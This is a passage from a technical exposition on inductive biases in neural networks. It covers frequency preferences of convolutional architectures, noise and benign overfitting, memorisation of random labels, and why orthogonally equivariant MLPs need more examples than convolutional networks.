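The linear model has one preferred direction per wave, ranked by m². Nobody can write down such a ranking for a real network, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues needed a way to estimate it. They started with the smallest possible classification task, two images x and x + v with opposite labels. A network f separates them easily if its output changes a lot between them. For a small v, that change is roughly v·∇f(x), where the gradient ∇f(x) is a list of how strongly the output responds to each pixel.

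An untrained network has random weights, so its gradient is random. The average squared response along v over random initialisations is vᵀCv, where C, the covariance matrix of the gradients, is the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ. If vᵀCv is small, few initialisations give a strong response along v, because by Markov's inequality the probability that the squared response reaches η is at most vᵀCv/η.

The algorithm follows from this:

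1. Draw a random set of weights from the distribution that the architecture normally starts from.
2. Estimate the gradient at a fixed image by raising and lowering each pixel in turn and recording the change in the output.
3. Repeat for many random sets of weights.
4. Find the principal components of the collected gradients, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the gradients vary along them. These are the NADs, with the most preferred first.

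No training images or labels enter the calculation. For a 32 by 32 image, each random network needs 2,048 evaluations, two for each pixel.

The researchers changed each pixel by 100, far more than the noise level of 3, and found that exact gradients from backpropagation did not give meaningful results. This remains unexplained, but they suspect that large changes capture the coarse shape of the function and hide small local fluctuations. The ranking therefore reflects something broader than the slope at a point, even though the theory uses that slope.

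A second method, based on how the gradient changes when the weights change, gave similar but noisier directions, which supports the ranking to some extent. In the linear pooling model, both methods give exactly the ordering by m², in agreement with Lemma 1.

The NADs of real networks are less regular. DenseNet-121's are not ordered from low to high frequency, and ResNet-18's look like combs of separate spikes when plotted by frequency. A single averaging filter would produce a smooth decline, so pooling's low-pass effect explains why a network treats frequencies differently but does not predict how a whole network ranks them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not explain how the layers combine to produce these shapes.

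### Why logistic regression and shallow MLPs have no ranking

Logistic regression computes f(x) = w·x before the final squashing function, so the gradient of f with respect to x is w. If the starting weights are independent, with mean zero and variance s², then C = s²I, where I is the identity matrix. Then vᵀCv = s² for every unit vector v, so all directions rank equally.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer of n units computes

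f(x) = Σ_k θ_k ReLU(φ_k · x)

Its gradient is the sum of θ_k φ_k over those units with φ_k·x > 0. Since the output weights θ_k are independent and have mean zero, the products between different units average to zero, and C is a sum of separate terms θ_k² φ_k φ_kᵀ, each counted only when φ_k·x > 0. The last condition looks as if it might favour the direction of x. But reversing the sign of φ_k leaves φ_k φ_kᵀ unchanged and switches an active unit off or an inactive one on. Since φ_k and −φ_k are equally likely, the condition simply halves the average. If the variances of the two sets of weights are s_θ² and s_φ², then

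C = (n/2) s_θ² s_φ² I

which again has no preferred direction. The nonlinearity makes the function more complicated without tilting it towards any particular pattern. Movahedi and colleagues state that the same property holds for ReLU MLPs of any depth, as the 2020 paper had conjectured from its measurements.

They also offered a reason why gradients from before training should predict what happens during it. Let R be the covariance of the training images. For a wide MLP with one hidden layer and a squared loss, they proved that C initially changes in proportion to R, so the change depends only on the data. For a wide linear convolutional network with one hidden layer and global average pooling, C initially changes in proportion to CRC. If the images vary equally in all directions, CRC is proportional to C², so a direction with a hundredth of another's initial response receives a ten-thousandth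 of the change, and the gap between them widens.

Movahedi and colleagues conjecture that the CRC rule holds approximately for other architectures. To check this, they trained LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer to tell animals from other objects in CIFAR-10 photographs. The gradient covariance of all three moved towards CRC early in training, which supports the rule as a description of that stage. However, their ResNet-18 and transformer had no normalisation layers, which most networks in practical use have.

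### Frequency preferences in linear convolutional networks

An architecture can favour particular frequencies even without pooling. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied networks with no pooling and no nonlinear functions. Such a network computes a weighted sum β·x whatever its depth. The convolutional and fully connected versions can therefore represent the same classifiers, but gradient descent leads them to different ones.

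When the data are separable and training drives an exponential loss to zero, the overall weight vector β of a fully connected linear network with one output, at any depth, ends up pointing in the same direction as the shortest β that gives every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In a linear convolutional network with filters as wide as the image, training instead favours a β made up of few frequencies.

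This is because convolution multiplies waves one frequency at a time. In a two-layer network, each Fourier coefficient of β is the product of one coefficient from each layer. Training of this kind tends towards solutions with a small sum of squared weights. The smallest sum of squares for two factors whose product has size c is 2c, reached when each factor has size √c. The smallest total for the whole network is therefore proportional to the sum of the coefficients' sizes instead of the sum of their squares. Suppose two classifiers have the same length, but one uses a single wave while the other spreads its strength equally over four. A fully connected network needs the same sum of squared weights to represent either one. A two-layer convolutional network needs twice as large a sum for the second as for the first, and a four-layer one needs 2.8 times as large a sum.

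The proof assumes that the weights converge in direction. For networks deeper than two layers, it guarantees only a stationary point of the objective, which may not be a global minimum.

The correct classifier for a Fourier pattern in D(v) uses one frequency, so a preference for few frequencies should help equally whether that frequency is low (broad stripes) or high (fine stripes). This fits well with the finding that accuracy evens out when pooling is removed.

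In practice, filters are much narrower than the image, which changes the bias. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, derived the smallest weight norm that a two-layer linear network needs to represent a function, for different filter widths. With a filter one pixel wide, this norm is the same as for a fully connected network, so no frequency is favoured. With a filter two pixels wide, neighbouring frequencies require similar weight norms, so the network can favour low or high frequencies, depending on the data. For inputs with one channel, adding more filters does not change the norm.

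Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, followed the training of a two-layer linear convolutional network. Each frequency in the filter grows at a rate set by its strength in the patterns that distinguish the classes. Growth is exponential at first, so small differences in rate soon produce large differences in strength. By the time the squared strength of one frequency has grown a hundredfold, that of another with half the growth rate has grown only tenfold. The leading frequencies then reduce the remaining error, which stops the others from growing. Pinson and colleagues call this a dominant frequency bias, and the dominant frequencies can be high or low.

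Experiments on four classes of CIFAR-10 photographs tested the idea. A linear fully connected network learned all the main differences between the classes after about 18,000 training samples and then began to overfit. The convolutional network needed many more samples but did not overfit, possibly because its filter used so few frequencies. A deeper network with ReLU and max-pooling learned the same differences in the same order, but it reached a lower loss than the theory can account for, so it must also have used features that class averages do not capture.

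### When small filters favour fine detail

Average pooling suppresses fine detail, but small filters can have the opposite effect. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) base this claim on the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, under which a pattern confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies. A network of 3 by 3 filters is therefore likely to respond to a wide range of frequencies, including high ones that a wider filter could exclude.

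To test this, they hid a signal that revealed the class in CIFAR-10 photographs, at low, medium or high frequencies, and trained linear networks on the altered images. With three hidden layers, all the architectures reached 100% accuracy when the signal had low frequencies. With a high-frequency signal the results diverged:

| Linear network, three hidden layers | Accuracy with high-frequency signal |
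|---|---:|
| Convolutional, small filters | 98.5% |
| Locally connected | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 41.2% |
| Convolutional, full-width filters | 41.0% |

Linear networks reach about 41% accuracy on unaltered photographs, so the last two networks gained almost nothing from the hidden signal. The locally connected network also has small filters, and its modest result shows that locality has a much larger effect when combined with weight sharing. The signal's strength differed between frequency bands, so the comparison between architectures is more reliable than comparisons between bands. The bias also depends on the data. In a related analysis, Ortega Caro and colleagues found no bias towards high frequencies on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with little useful fine detail.

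An architecture's frequency preference can also change with the optimiser. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) trained a linear convolutional network with two layers of 3 by 3 filters on synthetic data in which high frequencies carried the stronger signal. Under ordinary gradient descent, the same frequency band dominated whatever the size of the initial weights. Under sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, the network relied on the weak low frequencies if the initial weights were small and on the strong high ones if they were large.

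### Spectral bias means something else

The frequency in "spectral bias" is usually how fast a function's output changes as its input changes, whereas image frequency is how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) explains spectral bias using a fully connected network that learns a function of a single number. During training, the error shrinks quickly for the function's slow variations and slowly for its rapid wiggles.

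In image denoising, the network's output is an image, so the function it learns and the image it produces have the same frequencies. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) cites evidence that deep convolutional networks used for this task fit low image frequencies first, and so fail to remove low-frequency noise.

In D(v), the frequency of the image pattern can change without changing how quickly the correct rule varies with its input. The correct rules for broad bands and for a checkerboard differ only by a rotation of the input space, so they vary equally quickly. A bias towards slowly varying functions therefore doesn't make one rule easier to learn than the other.

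## What added noise does to generalisation

Researchers use "noise" for three things. Pixel noise is random variation in the images, present in both training and testing, such as w in the single-direction task D(v). Label noise means some training images have the wrong label. Test-time corruption is damage to the images, such as static or blur, that appears only after training. A network that performs well under one of these may perform badly under another.

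### Accuracy on D(v) at different noise levels

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated their experiment on the Fourier patterns at several noise levels σ, keeping the signal size and number of images fixed. Logistic regression labelled new images perfectly at every noise level. LeNet failed on a few patterns even without noise and got worse as σ rose. The other convolutional networks generalised well without noise but lost accuracy as σ rose. ResNet-18 seemed slightly more robust than the rest, for instance at σ = 1.

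The sign of v·x gives the right label at every noise level σ. More noise can only make this rule harder to find, and how much harder depends on the learner.

The template learner, which averages the training images, suffers from the noise twice, because some remains in the template and each new image brings its own. With n training images, its accuracy is

Φ( (ε²/σ²) · √(n/1,023) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For n = 10,000 this gives 99.9% at σ = 1, 78% at σ = 2 and 64% at σ = 3. Doubling the noise means that the learner needs sixteen times as many images for the same accuracy.

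Logistic regression does not show this decline. A counting argument suggests why, though it is reasoning about the task rather than a measurement. A linear rule that ignored v would have to fit the labels from the noise alone. Since the noise is independent of the labels, this amounts to fitting random labels on 10,000 random points in 1,023 dimensions. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that, for N points in d dimensions, the chance that a linear rule can fit random labels equals the chance that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads. This chance is 100% when N is at most d, 50% when N = 2d, and soon negligible beyond that. For 10,000 images it is below one in 10^1,500.

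So a linear rule that fits these training labels has to use v. Cover's count does not depend on σ, which is consistent with the perfect scores at every noise level. With only 1,000 training images, a linear rule could fit any set of labels using the noise alone, so it would no longer have to use v.

Nonlinear networks have no such protection. The convolutional networks can fit the training labels from noise, and the MLP that generalised perfectly at σ = 3 almost certainly can too, so capacity alone does not explain the failures. Raising σ strengthens the accidental patterns that a network can learn instead of v. The MLP probably still learns v because v predicts the label in all 10,000 images, but a convolutional network's bias towards other directions can outweigh that advantage.

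### ResNet-18 against an ideal observer

Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity*, found that ResNet-18 was almost perfect at a task that looks much like D(v). The network had to decide whether an image contained a faint pattern, such as a set of stripes (a "harmonic"). The images came from a simulated camera with 238 by 238 pixels, each catching about 300 photons on average. Photon counts vary randomly, here with a standard deviation of about 17 per pixel.

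They compared the network with an ideal observer, a calculation that knows the pattern and the noise statistics exactly and picks the more likely answer. No classifier can do better. Performance was measured by

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

where Z converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A classifier's sensitivity is 1 divided by the contrast at which it reaches d′ = 1.5, or about 77% correct answers if it favours neither answer. The comparison also included a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

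| Pattern | ResNet-18, sensitivity below ideal | Linear SVM, sensitivity below ideal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stripes | 3% | 63% |
| Faces | 6% | about 67% |
| Repetitive textures | 18% | 64% |
| Irregular textures | 60–67% | 60–67% |
| Stripes with scrambled pixels | 70% | about 62% |

The ranking on stripes is the reverse of that on D(v), where the linear classifier ranked first. Several differences between the experiments could explain the reversal.

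Reith and Wandell trained ResNet-18 on 300,000 distinct images, shown once each in 9,375 batches of 32, whereas Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed their networks only 10,000 images, 20 times each. The total numbers of presentations are similar, but memorising an image's noise doesn't help if the image is never shown again. When Reith and Wandell varied the number of distinct images while keeping the number of updates fixed, ResNet-18 improved until it had between 100,000 and 300,000. This agrees with the runs on D(v) in which ResNet-18 succeeded once it had more images. The number of images per pixel cannot explain the difference in results, since it was about 5 in the camera experiment and about 10 in D(v).

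The linear classifier, an SVM, had less training data. It was trained on 10,000 images of 56,644 pixels each, so by Cover's count it could have fitted any labels from the noise alone. For these numbers, the averaging calculation puts a template learner's sensitivity 48% below the ideal, so a shortage of images could explain much of the SVM's deficit. However, Reith and Wandell report that the SVM had stopped improving by 10,000 images. They also capped its fitting procedure at 1,000 iterations, which may have limited its performance.

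The classes also differ. In D(v) the network has to distinguish v from −v, and shifting a checkerboard by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares. If shifts wrap around at the edges, every Fourier pattern except uniform brightness can be shifted into its negative. A classifier that ignored position completely would then score 50% on new images, with or without noise. ResNet-18 ends with global average pooling, which discards much of the position information, although borders and strides preserve some of it. Detecting whether stripes are present is easier for such a network. Even there, the network must have used position to come within 3% of an observer that knows exactly where the stripes are.

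The noise was also milder in one respect. At d′ = 1.5, the class averages are 1.5 noise standard deviations apart, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.3 in D(v), compared with 3 in the main experiment. Reith and Wandell also used a different optimiser, Adam, with an initial learning rate of 0.001 instead of a maximum of 0.5. Training settings mattered in their experiment, as two older convolutional networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, converged only at a much smaller learning rate.

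No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. The evidence is strongest for the number of distinct images, because both groups varied it directly. But even with 300,000 images, ResNet-18 did not come close to the ideal observer on scrambled stripes or irregular textures. Scrambling spreads a pattern's strength over many frequencies, including some that the network handles poorly, so the architecture's bias toward certain frequencies still mattered with plenty of data.

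### How filters suppress background noise

Reith and Wandell also let a small patch of stripes appear in any of 16 places. ResNet-18 and the ideal observer were both about half as sensitive as when the patch had a single known place, while the SVM was only a quarter as sensitive. The SVM's linear rule has to add up the evidence from all 16 places, including the noise from the 15 empty ones.

Karp, Winston and colleagues (2021), in *Local Signal Adaptivity*, proved that a small convolutional network can learn to avoid this. Each of their images has k + 1 patches. One patch contains the pattern yw*, where w* has unit length and y is the label. The other k contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = (log k)/√k in every direction.

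For k = 1,000, σ is about 0.22. Suppose a linear convolutional classifier has the perfect filter, w*, and adds up the filter's responses to every patch. The pattern contributes +1 or −1, but the total contribution of the 1,000 noise patches has a standard deviation of 6.9, so the classifier is right only 56% of the time.

The network in the proof first passes each response z through

φ_b(z) = ReLU(z + b) − ReLU(−z + b)

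When b is negative, this function sets any response smaller than |b| to zero and shrinks the rest by |b|. With b = −0.7, the pattern still contributes 0.3 towards the correct label. On average, only one or two of the thousand noise patches still contribute anything, typically less than 0.1 each, so the network now labels almost every image correctly.

Karp and colleagues showed that stochastic gradient descent finds both the filter and the threshold from a random start. The filter turns towards w* because the pattern pushes it in a consistent direction, while the noise patches do not. Once the filter responds strongly enough, the noise patches cause enough errors to push b down. Training reaches at most 1% error with a number of images that grows polynomially with k. The proof assumes new images at every step, so it covers finding a signal but not memorising a fixed training set.

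The network was compared with its neural tangent kernel (NTK), a linearised version that keeps the random features the network had before training. With a fixed number of random filters, this version gets at least 10% of images wrong, whatever its remaining weights. The proof covers only one noise level, σ² = 1/d, where d is the number of pixels in a patch.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels and placed on noisy backgrounds of 32 by 32. A 10-layer WideResNet (a ResNet with more filters per layer) and its neural tangent kernel (NTK) were trained at each noise level. The table gives the share of its noise-free accuracy that each model kept at the highest noise level.

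| Task and background | WideResNet | NTK |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten classes, photographs of plants | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Four vehicle classes, photographs of animals | 97.3% | 76.4% |
| Animals or vehicles, photographs of plants | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Animals or vehicles, Gaussian noise | 96.8% | 85.5% |

These results show the value of learning the features. They do not show that convolution is necessary, since the comparison has no trained MLP.

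Thresholding also requires the signal to stand out from the noise somewhere in the image. On D(v), a Fourier pattern is spread over the whole image, so a 3 by 3 filter of unit length picks up a signal of only about 0.09, against noise of 3. A threshold high enough to remove the noise would also remove the pattern. A network can therefore ignore a busy background in a photograph and still fail on D(v).

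### Learning the signal or memorising the noise

Overfitting is "benign" when a network fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. When the training set is fixed, a network can reach a low training loss by learning the signal or by memorising the noise in each image. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) worked out when each happens in a simple model.

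Each image has two patches. One contains yμ, where μ is a fixed pattern, and the other contains Gaussian noise ξ perpendicular to μ, much as in D(v). The network applies its filters to both patches, passes the responses through max(0, z)^q with q > 2, and adds them up. Gradient descent changes a filter only by adding multiples of μ and of the noise vectors in the training images, so at any time

w = w₀ ± γ μ/‖μ‖² + Σ_i ρ_i ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖²

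Here w₀ is the filter's random starting value, γ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and ρ_i measures how much of the noise in image i it has memorised.

Learning the signal competes with memorising the noise. All n images contribute to the growth of γ because they share the pattern μ, but only image i contributes to the growth of ρ_i, so that growth is divided by n. However, a noise vector may be much longer than the signal, which speeds up memorisation. Because q is greater than 2, growth accelerates, and whichever quantity gets ahead early fits the training images first. The remaining error then shrinks, which slows the growth of the other quantity.

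Let SNR be the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the noise, or ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d), where d is the number of pixels in a patch and σ_p is the noise level. The time that memorisation needs, divided by the time that learning the signal needs, is

n · SNR^q

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the network learns the signal and does well on new images if this number is large. If it is small, the network memorises the noise, and its test loss stays high however low its training loss falls. For q = 3, the network needs eight times as many training images if the SNR is halved.

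For D(v), with q = 3 and 10,000 images, this formula gives 2.4 at σ = 0.5, 0.3 at σ = 1 and 0.01 at σ = 3. The measured accuracies also fall as the noise grows, but the theorem does not apply to D(v). For q = 3, it requires the number of pixels to be at least of the order of n⁴ times the fourth power of the number of filters. With 10,000 images, n⁴ alone is 10^16, while D(v) has 1,024 pixels. The formula can explain why noise leads to memorisation, but not why the outcome depends on v, because the pattern enters it only through its length, so it gives the same answer for broad bands and fine stripes.

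Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (2023) extends the analysis to ordinary ReLU units and to classes that no linear rule can separate. But according to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks still assumes that the dimension is much larger than the number of examples.

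### Fitting wrong labels

With completely random labels, there is no rule for a network to find. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard image networks still fitted the training data when CIFAR-10 photographs were given random labels, when each photograph's pixels were shuffled differently, and when the photographs were replaced with pure Gaussian noise. The training settings were the same as for the original photographs.

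The networks began to converge sooner on shuffled or Gaussian pixels than on photographs with random labels, probably because photographs of the same kind of object resemble one another, which makes it harder to give them different labels. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the training data. As the share of random labels approached 100%, the error on new images rose towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

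Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the same networks have a small gap between training and test error on true labels and a large one on random labels. They conclude that limited capacity cannot explain the small gap, because a network with limited capacity would have failed to fit the random labels. Explicit regularisation doesn't explain it either, since the original experiments found it neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

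Memorising a wrong label need not affect predictions on other images. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) gives an extreme example, a learner that stores the label of every training example, right or wrong, and repeats it if exactly the same input comes back. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples that share its relevant features. If the inputs also contain enough irrelevant detail, new ones almost never match a stored one, so the learner fits every wrong label and still predicts almost as well as possible. Neural networks do not separate memorisation from prediction so cleanly, and in those that failed on D(v), memorised noise evidently affected predictions on new images.

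Batch normalisation also influences memorisation. It rescales the signals between layers using averages over a batch of images, and is standard in ResNets. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) compares LeNets with and without it on four data sets containing 5% noisy examples. The loss on the noisy examples approached zero much faster with batch normalisation. This may be one reason why ResNet-18 fitted all its training images on D(v) while the original LeNet did not, though nobody has tested that directly.

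Built-in invariance might limit memorisation, because a shift-invariant network must give an image and its shifted copy the same label. In *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026) ask how large such a network must be to fit a given two-class data set. They measure the distance between two images after shifting one to match the other as closely as possible, then divide each class into groups of nearby images. The groups can be large far from the other class but must be small close to it. The size of their network depends on the number and geometry of these groups, not directly on the number of images.

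The proof also provides a way to build the network. Its first layer has random filters, and each filter in its second layer recognises at least one group. Dirksen and colleagues compared the result with a fully connected network built in the same way:

- On MNIST, the convolutional network needed fewer units in its second layer. On CIFAR-10 it needed slightly more.
- It needed more parameters in total on both, because each of its second-layer filters covers the whole image.
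- When they added horizontally shifted copies, so that each image appeared in four positions, the fully connected network needed 3.98 times as many second-layer units as the convolutional one on MNIST and 3.92 times as many on CIFAR-10.

Invariance therefore makes the data easier to fit when they contain shifted copies. These figures describe networks that an algorithm constructed to fit the data, using units that output only 0 or 1. They do not show what gradient descent would find, or how well the networks would label new images.

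Shift invariance does not stop a network from memorising noisy images. Practically no noisy image in D(v) is a shifted copy of another, so a large enough invariant network can give each one its own label. On the Fourier patterns (other than uniform brightness), such a network could fit all the training labels but would classify only half of the new images correctly, because a shift can turn v into −v.

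### Corruption that appears only at test time

In all the experiments on D(v), the training and test images had the same amount of noise. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) describes what happens when the kind of noise changes between training and testing. The researchers trained copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer ResNet, from scratch on photographs in 16 classes, with a different distortion for each copy. They then tested each copy on the other distortions.

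Compared with training on ordinary colour photographs, training on one distortion slightly improved performance on a few others and hurt it on some. The failure to generalise was clearest between uniform noise, which changes pixels by random amounts within a fixed range, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look alike, but networks trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

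A network's robustness to the noise in its training images is therefore a poor guide to its robustness in general. This also limits what can be concluded from Karp and colleagues' results, since their WideResNets were trained and tested on the same kind of background.

Switching from clean to noisy images would not harm a linear classifier on D(v) if its weights started at zero. When it trains without noise, every update is a multiple of v, so later noise perpendicular to v does not change its output. A deep network has no such guarantee, because its training images never varied in those directions and so provided no training signal for ignoring them.

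## Why fully connected networks ignore the arrangement of pixels

Shuffling the pixels of every image in a data set in the same way makes the pictures unrecognisable to people, but it does not change the accuracy of an MLP trained and tested on the shuffled images. This is because the training procedure has a symmetry that, with common training settings, covers every rotation and reflection of the space of images, including pixel shuffles. Li and colleagues used this symmetry to prove that MLPs need far more examples than convolutional networks on some tasks. It also explains why the MLPs tested on D(v) did equally well for every pattern v.

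### Training in rotated coordinates

A grey image with d pixels is a point in d-dimensional space. An orthogonal matrix R rotates or reflects that space, which is different from turning the picture on its side. It replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of all the pixels but preserves every length and angle. A fixed shuffle of the pixels is a special case in which each sum contains a single pixel.

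Let A(S)(x) be the label that a training procedure A gives to a new image x after training on the labelled set S. Let RS be the same set with every image multiplied by R. The procedure is orthogonally equivariant if, for every orthogonal R,

A(RS)(Rx) = A(S)(x)

Training usually starts from random weights, so the equation means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Two runs can still give different predictions for the same image.

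Linear regression is the simplest case. Let the columns of X be the training images and let y hold their labels. With a step size of η, gradient descent replaces w with

w − ηX(Xᵀw − y)

Suppose a second person trains on the rotated images RX and starts from the rotated weights Rw. The scores on the training images are the same as before, because RᵀR is the identity and so (RX)ᵀ(Rw) = Xᵀw. The errors are therefore the same too, and the second person's new weights are

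Rw − ηRX(Xᵀw − y) = R[w − ηX(Xᵀw − y)]

These are the first person's new weights, rotated by R. The same happens at every later step, and both people give a new image the same score because (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x.

The second person can choose the starting weights without knowing R if the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and equal variance. Rotating such weights does not change their distribution.

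In a deep MLP, the argument applies to the first layer. That layer computes Wx, and everything after it depends on the image only through Wx. If the images become Rx and the first-layer weights become WRᵀ, the product is still Wx, so the later layers receive the same inputs. The gradient with respect to W is a sum of terms δxᵀ, where δ measures how the loss responds to each first-layer unit. On rotated images each term becomes δxᵀRᵀ, so the updated first-layer weights still equal those of the network trained on the original images, multiplied by Rᵀ. The later layers receive identical updates, and the two networks' predictions agree throughout training.

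This symmetry holds for an MLP of any depth and width, and only the first layer's weights need to be initialised from a Gaussian. Momentum, a penalty on the sum of squared weights (an L2 penalty) and a changing learning rate all preserve it. A network with a fully connected first layer followed by convolutions also has this symmetry.

A convolutional network generally cannot compensate for a rotation R of its input vectors through any choice of weights, because multiplying its first layer by Rᵀ does not generally give a small filter repeated at every position.

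### An example with one bright or dark pixel

Li and colleagues illustrate the drawback of this symmetry with very simple images. In each image, one of the d pixels, chosen at random, is +1 or −1, and the others are zero. The label is the sign of the nonzero pixel.

Suppose an orthogonally equivariant learner trains on fewer than d/2 of these images. At least half of all new images then have their non-zero pixel in a place where every training image was zero. Let x be such an image, and let R be the reflection that reverses the sign of that pixel and leaves the others alone. R changes none of the training images, so RS = S, but it turns x into −x. Equivariance then gives

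A(S)(x) = A(RS)(Rx) = A(S)(−x)

The learner is therefore as likely to output "+1" for x as for −x. These two images are equally common and have opposite labels, so it gets half of them wrong. Its overall error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

In an MLP, the gradient for the weights attached to a pixel is proportional to the pixel's value. If the pixel is zero in every training image, those weights keep the random values they started with.

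A random training set contains some pixels more than once, so the error is slightly higher than it would be without repeats. With d/2 training images, where d is the number of pixels in an image, about 61% of new images contain a pixel that never appeared in training, and the error is at least 30%. Reducing the error below 1% takes about 3.9d training images, or about 4,000 for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

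Suppose an image's label is the sign of the sum of its pixels. A convolutional network with a one-pixel filter can add up the filter's responses to get a multiple of that sum. It needs only one training image to learn whether the multiple should be positive, and then it labels every image correctly. An MLP can represent the same rule by giving every pixel the same weight, but nothing in training makes it treat an unseen pixel like the others.

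### Comparing the energy of two halves

The main theorem in Li and colleagues uses images of 2d pixels with independent standard Gaussian values. The label is

y = sign(x₁² + … + x_d² − x_(d+1)² − … − x_(2d)²)

The task is to decide which half of the image has the larger sum of squared pixel values, often called its energy. By the theorem, every orthogonally equivariant learner needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d² to get its error below some fixed level. A suitable two-layer convolutional network can reach any error ε with roughly (1/ε)·log(1/ε) examples, however large the image is.

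The lower bound holds because an equivariant learner does equally well on every rotated version of a task. Rotating Gaussian images leaves their distribution unchanged, so only the labelling rule changes. A learner that succeeds on the original rule must therefore be able to identify any of the rotated rules from its labels. Li and colleagues show that these include at least (C/ε)^(d(d−1)/2) rules, for some constant C, any two of which disagree on at least a fraction ε of images. Each label supplies at most one bit, so the learner needs a number of labels proportional to d² to identify the right rule.

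The convolutional network in the proof squares every pixel, averages the squares within each half and combines the two averages. This leaves very little to learn, but the network also suits the task unusually well because its pooling windows are exactly the two halves. The proof therefore shows that a constant number of examples is enough for a network designed for this problem. The lower bound for MLPs is much more general, because it covers every width, depth and learning rate.

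A related result concerns predicting a number, Σ α_i x_i², with one unknown coefficient for each of d pixels. Rotating the images turns squares into products of different pixels, so an equivariant learner has to handle any sum Σ β_ij x_i x_j, which has d(d+1)/2 unknown coefficients. Each example supplies one equation. For 1,024 pixels, an equivariant learner needs about 470,000 examples to reduce the squared error to a tenth of the target's average square. A convolutional network that squares each pixel and learns one output weight per pixel needs about 1,000.

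Li and colleagues also used SGD to train networks to classify 32 by 32 pixel colour images by whether the first colour channel had a larger norm than the second. The images were either Gaussian noise or CIFAR-10 photographs. The three-layer convolutional networks had 3 by 3 filters, ten feature maps in each hidden layer and global average pooling, for a total of about 1,260 weights. The three-layer MLPs had 10,000 units in each hidden layer and about 131 million weights. The convolutional networks consistently did better on new images of both kinds.

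The result on photographs goes beyond the theorem, whose proof requires the distribution of images to stay the same under any rotation. But convolutional networks still have an advantage on this task, because global average pooling sums each feature map over all positions, much as computing a channel's norm involves a sum over all positions. The label also has nothing to do with what the photographs show, so the experiment doesn't measure how large the gap would be in object recognition.

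### The earlier result on irrelevant features

The argument from rotation is older than this comparison of architectures. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied how well learning methods perform when most input features are irrelevant. Ng's version of the symmetry, rotational invariance, covers rotations but not reflections. Rotationally invariant methods include logistic regression with an L2 penalty, support vector machines with most kernels, and neural networks trained by backpropagation from a spherically symmetric initialisation, such as a Gaussian.

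Ng proved that for any rotationally invariant learning method, there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether one input exceeds a threshold, yet the method needs a number of examples at least proportional to the number of inputs, n. The proof starts from a linear classification problem in n dimensions that is already known to need that many examples. Rotating this problem can make the label depend on only one input, but a rotationally invariant method still needs just as many examples.

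An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, breaks the rotational symmetry. The weight vector (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives approximately (0.71, 0.71), which has an L1 norm of about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours rules that use few of the original inputs. With this penalty, the number of examples that logistic regression needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs.

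In simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant input, Ng increased the number of inputs to 1,000. The error stayed very low with the L1 penalty but approached 50% with the L2 penalty.

Li and colleagues point out that Ng's hard problem can depend on the learning method, so a problem that is hard for an MLP might be easy for the same MLP trained with a different learning rate. Their lower bound concerns a single task that is hard for every orthogonally equivariant method. It also grows with d², while Ng's grows with d, because rotating a comparison of energies produces a much larger family of rules than rotating a linear rule.

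### Why Adam has less symmetry

Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, follows a path that depends on the choice of coordinates. It divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's past gradients, which on the first step leaves little more than the sign of each gradient. For example, a gradient of (3, 1) produces a step in the direction (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), but the step still goes in the direction (1, 1) instead of (0, 1.41), which is the original step rotated by the same angle.

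Reordering the inputs only reorders the gradients and the numbers that divide them, so Adam keeps the symmetry under permutations. It also keeps the symmetry under changes of sign. The reflection in the one-pixel example only changes a sign, so the lower bound of 1/4 holds for an MLP trained with Adam too. Li and colleagues list the conditions for each kind of symmetry in fully connected networks:

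| Changes to the inputs that leave predictions the same | Optimiser | Start of the first layer | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rotation or reflection | SGD, momentum | Independent Gaussian | L2 |
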